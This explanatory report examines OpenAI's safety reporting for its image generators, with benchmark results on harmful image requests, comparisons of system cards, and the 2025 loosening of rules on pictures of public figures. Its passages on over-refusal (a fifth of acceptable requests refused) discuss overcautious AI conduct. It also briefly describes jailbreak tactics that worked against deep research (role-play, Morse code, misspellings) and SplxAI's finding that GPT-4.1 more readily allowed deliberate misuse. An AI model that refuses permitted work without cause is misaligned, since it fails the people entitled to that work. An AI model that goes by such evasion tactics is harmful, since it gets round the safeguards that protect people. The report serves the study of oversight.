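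A broader benchmark, *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers both forged documents and dangerous instructions. It tests for what the researchers call functional visual harm, which is harm from what an image enables people to do and not just from what it shows. They tested 11 image generators on 669 requests for images that would guide a harmful action, fabricate evidence, imitate an app or website, borrow the authority of an institution, or make harmful content more persuasive.

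On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, refused the most, at 5.38%, or 36 requests. GPT Image 1.5 refused 24. Three AI judges scored how completely each image achieved the harmful aim, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 4.93 on this measure and 4.20 on how usable its images were. Human ratings of 300 images from all the generators agreed closely with the judges' scores.

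Fabricated evidence was the least usable kind of image, scoring 3.57 for usability across all the generators, compared with 4.09 for persuasive material. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores are opinions about how an image looks, and no one tested whether the fake receipts would fool an accountant.

These results look far worse than OpenAI's own figures for wrongdoing, in which Images 2.0 showed a forbidden image on 2.45% of hostile prompts. But the requests and definitions differ, as they did in the audits of hateful images. Many *FVH-Bench* requests are for documents that have innocent versions, and OpenAI may not count all of the resulting images as violations.

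Better filters could help. Zhu and colleagues tested several on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of similar types. Safety classifiers that saw only the image caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when given a general safety policy, and 90.8% when it had to check separately for each way an image could help someone do harm. It wrongly flagged none of the harmless images, but with only 200 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. People make 4 billion images a week, so even a 0.1% rate would wrongly block 4 million images a week.

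A filter also can't distinguish a user who wants a blank invoice for a new business from one who wants a fake invoice to cheat a client. The person who receives the document is often better able to stop the fraud. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the underlying record, for instance by comparing a payment screenshot with the company's ledger. This works even if the forger has removed every trace of the image's origin.

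### The case for skipping the 2025 tests

OpenAI could defend the footnote by pointing out that it had already assessed GPT-4o, and that the 2025 generator was weaker than the ones it tested in 2026. This defence is fairly good for biological threats, because GPT-4o was rated low even before safeguards, two levels below the level that would have required OpenAI to hold back the release. The generator drew on GPT-4o's knowledge, so it was unlikely to depict a dangerous procedure that the model couldn't describe in words.

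The benchmark evidence also suggests that an older generator would be less dangerous. Among the 11 systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, those that followed prompts more accurately produced more usable harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Both OpenAI models they tested are newer than the March 2025 generator. So the expert's findings about Images 2.0 don't show that OpenAI missed a serious biological danger a year earlier.

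The weak point is the assumption that testing text is enough, because pictures can make the same information easier to use. When Zhu and colleagues asked people to compare 100 harmful images with text versions of the same material, the participants rated the images as more useful for all five kinds of harm. The differences were largest for fabricated evidence and imitation apps or websites, where appearance matters most, but images were also better at guiding harmful actions. A biological test could also have been simple. OpenAI's 2026 test consisted of a series of prompts and an expert's review of the images. A similar check in 2025 would probably have found little, but it would have given OpenAI evidence about images rather than only an inference from text.

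The defence is less convincing for persuasion. We can't infer how people respond to a fake photograph from a low rating for GPT-4o's voice, and OpenAI had thought voice different enough from text to deserve its own study. GPT-4o had barely reached medium, and still pictures seem very unlikely to raise it to high, so a test probably wouldn't have stopped the launch. But OpenAI could have shown some participants a political article with a fabricated photograph and others the same article without one. The difference in their opinions would have been direct evidence of how much realistic pictures of politicians add to persuasion, at the time OpenAI was deciding to allow them.

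## How the scrutiny compared with that of a new release

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator and relaxed the rules on what ChatGPT would draw. Careful testing of the generator could still involve little scrutiny of the rules. For example, testing whether the safeguards enforce the new rules would not show whether the rules themselves are safe.

OpenAI published a fair amount about how well its filters worked, and very little about whether the new rules were a good idea.

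### Five releases compared

The table compares the public safety record of the addendum with those of GPT-4o itself and three later versions of the image generator.

| | GPT-4o | 4o image generation | Images 1.5 | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 21 April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Safety report | 8 August 2024 | Launch day | None | Launch day | 8 September 2026, linked from the launch post |
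| Outside testers | Over 100 red teamers, METR, Apollo Research | Red teamers, number not given | None reported | None named, apart from a bioweapons expert who may have been external | None reported |
| Safety comparison | Voice against text in the same model | DALL·E 3, on demographic bias only | None | None | Images 2.0, on the same prompts |
| Severe-risk tests | All four tracked risks | None beyond GPT-4o's | None reported | Biological | Biological and cyber |
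| Reasons for changing image rules | Image output not yet released | A few sentences | None | Reason for a new biological rule | No new rule announced |

The addendum compares well on timing with the original GPT-4o system card. That card came out 87 days after the model's launch, although much of it concerned a voice mode that OpenAI was still preparing to release.

GPT-4o received far more outside scrutiny than its image generator did. OpenAI reported that the model's red teamers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and worked from early March to late June 2024, so they continued for about six weeks after the model's release. OpenAI also brought in METR and Apollo Research only after releasing the text version. The addendum came out the day the image generator launched, so all the tests it describes took place before the public had access.

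Outside testers looked for ways around the safeguards of 4o image generation. OpenAI noted in the acknowledgements that taking part in the tests did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. So we can learn about the generator from their work, but we can't treat their participation as outside approval of the decision to allow pictures of politicians.

OpenAI's reports have since improved in some ways and weakened in others. The addendum describes outside red teaming but no severe-risk tests, while the Images 2.5 card includes severe-risk tests and a proper baseline but names no outside testers. Neither document has all three, and they cover different generators. OpenAI launched the next version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026), and again published a card.

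### Images 1.5, the release without a card

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a system card or an addendum for Images 1.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images โฉมใหม่มาแล้ว*, the Thai edition of its long launch post, covers editing, text, speed and price, but has no safety section and no link to a safety report. The closest it comes is the credits, which list 22 people under safety, integrity, policy and trust. They presumably did some work on the release, but the post doesn't describe it.

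The Images 2.0 card supports the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI mentions both earlier generators, linking to the addendum for the March 2025 one but to the launch post for Images 1.5.

Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes the launch as part of a company "code red" to catch up with Google's image generator. The rush may explain the missing card, though OpenAI hasn't given a reason.

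The omission has a reasonable defence. If OpenAI kept the same rules and filters, the addendum still described most of what a reader would want to know. Making a generator four times faster does not usually call for a safety report, and a new report on every update would soon become a formality.

Besides speed, OpenAI advertised edits that keep a person's appearance the same from one version of a picture to the next. It also let users upload their own likeness once and reuse it in later images. The addendum had named photo editing as a new risk, and a generator that preserves faces better is also better at harmful edits. The launch post has paired examples from the old and new generators, but they compare quality rather than safety. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that a poster of deep-sea creatures was about 70% scientifically accurate.

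Keeping the same filters doesn't guarantee the same results, because a new generator may respond differently to hostile prompts, as the Images 2.5 models later did. The results can be better or worse, and testing is needed to find out which.

The gap also affects the later cards. OpenAI wrote that the Images 2.0 safety stack had "the same foundations" as the Images 1.5 stack, and that the Images 2.5 stack had the same foundations as the 2.0 stack. Tracing these foundations back leads to the December 2025 launch post for Images 1.5, which discusses editing and doesn't describe them. For the 18 weeks between that post and the release of Images 2.0, the newest public account of the safeguards was at least nine months old and described an older generator.

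By September 2026, OpenAI had returned to its earlier practice. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* has a short safety section that links to the system card.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

In spring 2025, publishing a safety report on launch day was better than average. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 2 February (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025), but published its system card 23 days later. Willison (*Deep research System Card*, 2025) noted that OpenAI was giving the tool to its much cheaper Plus plan on the day the card came out.

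*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) criticised the delay. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), though, the company had done safety and severe-risk tests before the first launch, and tested the tool further in the following weeks before giving it to more people. If so, only the report was late, and customers on the expensive plan served as a limited first group.

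The deep research card is also more informative than the addendum in ways that matter here:

- OpenAI compared the new tool with its older models. Red teamers saw answers from different models and ranked them by safety, and they preferred deep research to GPT-4o 59.2% of the time, with a margin of 3.9 points.
- It described tactics that had worked against the tool, such as role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings.
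- It gave an example of a failure. One red teamer had used deep research to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

The addendum has none of these for safety. OpenAI gave no example of a forbidden image that its red teamers had obtained and did not say which tricks worked, though it had reported such things a month earlier. The same ranking exercise would have worked for pictures. OpenAI could have shown testers a DALL·E 3 image and a 4o image made from the same hostile prompt and asked which was more harmful.

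OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a text model, in mid-April without a safety report. OpenAI said this was because it was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. When CyberScoop asked for clarification, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post saying OpenAI would concentrate its safety tests on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

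SplxAI, a company that sells red teaming, tested GPT-4.1 by setting it up as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and running over 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. This result overstates the difference for careful customers, because SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. The results improved after SplxAI spent four to five hours writing new instructions. But many businesses would have switched models and kept their old instructions, so the test found a real danger that OpenAI could have warned them about in a safety report.

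OpenAI might have skipped the addendum too under the standard it later applied to GPT-4.1. GPT-4o was ten months old in March 2025, and adding image generation didn't obviously make it more powerful overall than the best models of the day. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a report anyway.

Other companies did no better at reporting on their new models that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, and hadn't published one by 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn wrote about it. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Google, OpenAI and others had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on their most powerful new models, with results on dangerous capabilities, fairness and bias, and adversarial testing.

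Those promises are a standard that OpenAI didn't write alone. The addendum meets it on bias and adversarial testing, but covers dangerous capabilities only by referring back to GPT-4o. The promises concern powerful new models, though, and don't mention a company changing what its safeguards are supposed to stop while keeping them working.

### Who examined the policy change from outside

Outsiders could examine the new rules only after OpenAI put them into effect. Willison examined them on launch day and quoted the passage on public figures in full. Two days later, in a post about Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, he welcomed the change. He wrote that when OpenAI was the only lab with models worth using, it had felt as if San Francisco's values "were being pushed on the entire world". His complaint is more persuasive because he shares many of those values.

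Within the week, The Decoder described the rules and suggested commercial and political motives for them. It also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests for Studio Ghibli's style on copyright grounds, although OpenAI said it allowed studio styles. This was useful because it showed that people couldn't work out the policy just by trying the product.

Some of the coverage was wrong. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* said ChatGPT would now "override its filter" if a user asked. OpenAI had narrowed the rules but announced no such override, and the filters still applied to whatever remained forbidden. The article made the release seem much more dangerous than it was.

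No regulator or civil-society group seems to have published a detailed assessment of the new image rules in those first weeks. Several experts responded in mid-April, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its severe-risk framework, and some of their comments also apply to images. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, a maker of tools against manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that "downgrading deception" looked like a mistake. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

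An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI sided with the company, speaking anonymously because his employer didn't allow him to speak publicly. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, since it is hard to test for before release.

Apart from The Decoder's observation about Ghibli, this scrutiny was mostly commentary on documents. The reporters and researchers who tested the new permissions more thoroughly published their results later, and none could compare the old and new rules on the same generator.

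### Three views of the decision

Jang argues for the looser rules by saying that refusals have downsides developers rarely take into account. She quotes her colleague Jason Kwon, who compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that never leaves harbour.

On this view, OpenAI didn't lower its standard by making its rules more precise. It banned images of public figures when its filters were crude, and dropped the ban once it had a monitor that could reason about what a picture showed. The change wasn't a complete surprise either, because OpenAI had promised more creative freedom six weeks before the launch, in the February version of its Model Spec, the public guide to how its models should behave.

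Jang also argues that developers learn things from use that they can't foresee, and that changing a policy in response is not a failure. The events of the first week support her. OpenAI's testers tried to predict how people would misuse the generator, but the first big controversy was about family photographs redrawn as Ghibli cartoons, which the addendum doesn't mention.

OpenAI will hear more from users about refusals than about harm. A user who can't get a harmless picture knows it at once and can complain, but a councillor whose face appears in a fake photograph may not see it for weeks, and may never find out that ChatGPT made it. A company that adjusts its rules to the complaints it receives will therefore tend to loosen them further, even if everyone involved is trying to be fair.

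Learning from use also means mistakes happen at full scale. UTS mentions a claim that the generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour. OpenAI had released deep research to a small group first, but it gave the new image generator and the new rules to free and paying users at nearly the same time. If abuse had then risen, it would have been hard to tell whether the better generator, the looser rules or the extra users had caused it. OpenAI could have launched with the old rules and relaxed them one at a time, or first tested each new permission on a random few per cent of accounts.

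Those who thought the rules were still too strict also have a good argument. Windows Central's *I love ChatGPT-4o's unhinged image-generation capabilities* expressed enjoyment of the new freedom and fear that OpenAI would soon take it away. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT refused about a fifth of acceptable requests in the violence, abuse and hate category, and users have no real way to appeal. Jang wrote that AI lab employees shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what people may create, but employees still decided what counts as a neutral use of a swastika and trained a monitor to apply their answer to everyone.

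The critics' best argument is about who made the decision and on what evidence. So many people use ChatGPT that its rule on public figures works a little like a public rule, and affects people who have never used it. OpenAI changed the rule alone, announced the change on the day it took effect, and then measured how well its filters enforced the new version. The people depicted seem to have had no warning, whereas users got two weeks' notice when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026.

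OpenAI had also imposed the old ban alone, so the objection that it acted alone applies to the old rule as much as the new one. Private companies set rules for their products all the time, and a consultation might have favoured well-organised groups over ordinary people who want to make jokes about their government.

The lack of evidence is harder to excuse. The addendum's reasons are thin. It has one sentence about beneficial uses for public figures, and one about learning from real-world usage and finding the right balance for borderline cases of violence and bullying. It gives only a general aim of supporting uses like education for hateful symbols. Jang's essay has better arguments, but it contains no data, and she published it in a personal newsletter after the launch.

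OpenAI probably had useful data, in the form of the 250,000 requests for pictures of politicians that ChatGPT had rejected before the 2024 US election. If the company had kept them, its staff could have read a random 1,000 and sorted them into jokes, lessons, likely forgeries and so on. For a share p in a sample of n, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a sample of 1,000 requests, the margin of error is never more than 3.1 points. A few days' work would have shown roughly how much legitimate use the ban was blocking and how much misuse it was stopping. If 2% of the requests looked like attempts at forgery, the result would have supported Jang, while 40% would have supported her critics. The estimate would have been rough, because intentions are hard to read from a short prompt, but it would have been evidence about the rule and not just its enforcement.

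OpenAI could also have said in advance what would make it change its policy, such as a certain number of confirmed election fakes. It promised only to monitor usage and adjust the policy if needed. In the Images 2.5 card, a year and a half later, it wrote that it had "evaluated how harms manifest in production", but didn't say what it had found.

### What a developer would have to report now

In March 2025, OpenAI's reporting on the release was voluntary. California and the EU have since introduced duties that cover some changes to existing models.

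California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A model counts as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing it used to train GPT-4o, so we can't say whether the law would have covered it. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but adding image output to a model that had only produced text and speech would be a strong candidate.

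Even if the law had applied, it would have required little of OpenAI regarding the new rules. The report it requires must list the kinds of output a model can produce and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. OpenAI would have had to state the remaining restrictions, but not explain why it had dropped others or test the effects of dropping them. If it had loosened the filters without changing the model, it probably wouldn't have needed a new report.

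SB 53 is stricter about changes to a developer's severe-risk framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 would probably count as a material change today, but its decision to allow realistic pictures of politicians wouldn't.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final code, published that July, requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", which includes using deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. This requirement applies to the most capable models, and the EU presumes a model is one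 of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Signatories, including OpenAI, must report on these models to the EU's AI Office, and update the report if they have reason to think their earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Dropping a safeguard against fake pictures of politicians could require an update, even if the model stayed the same. But OpenAI could conclude that still pictures add too little to the risk to matter. Since the full report goes to the regulator, the public might never see the reasoning.
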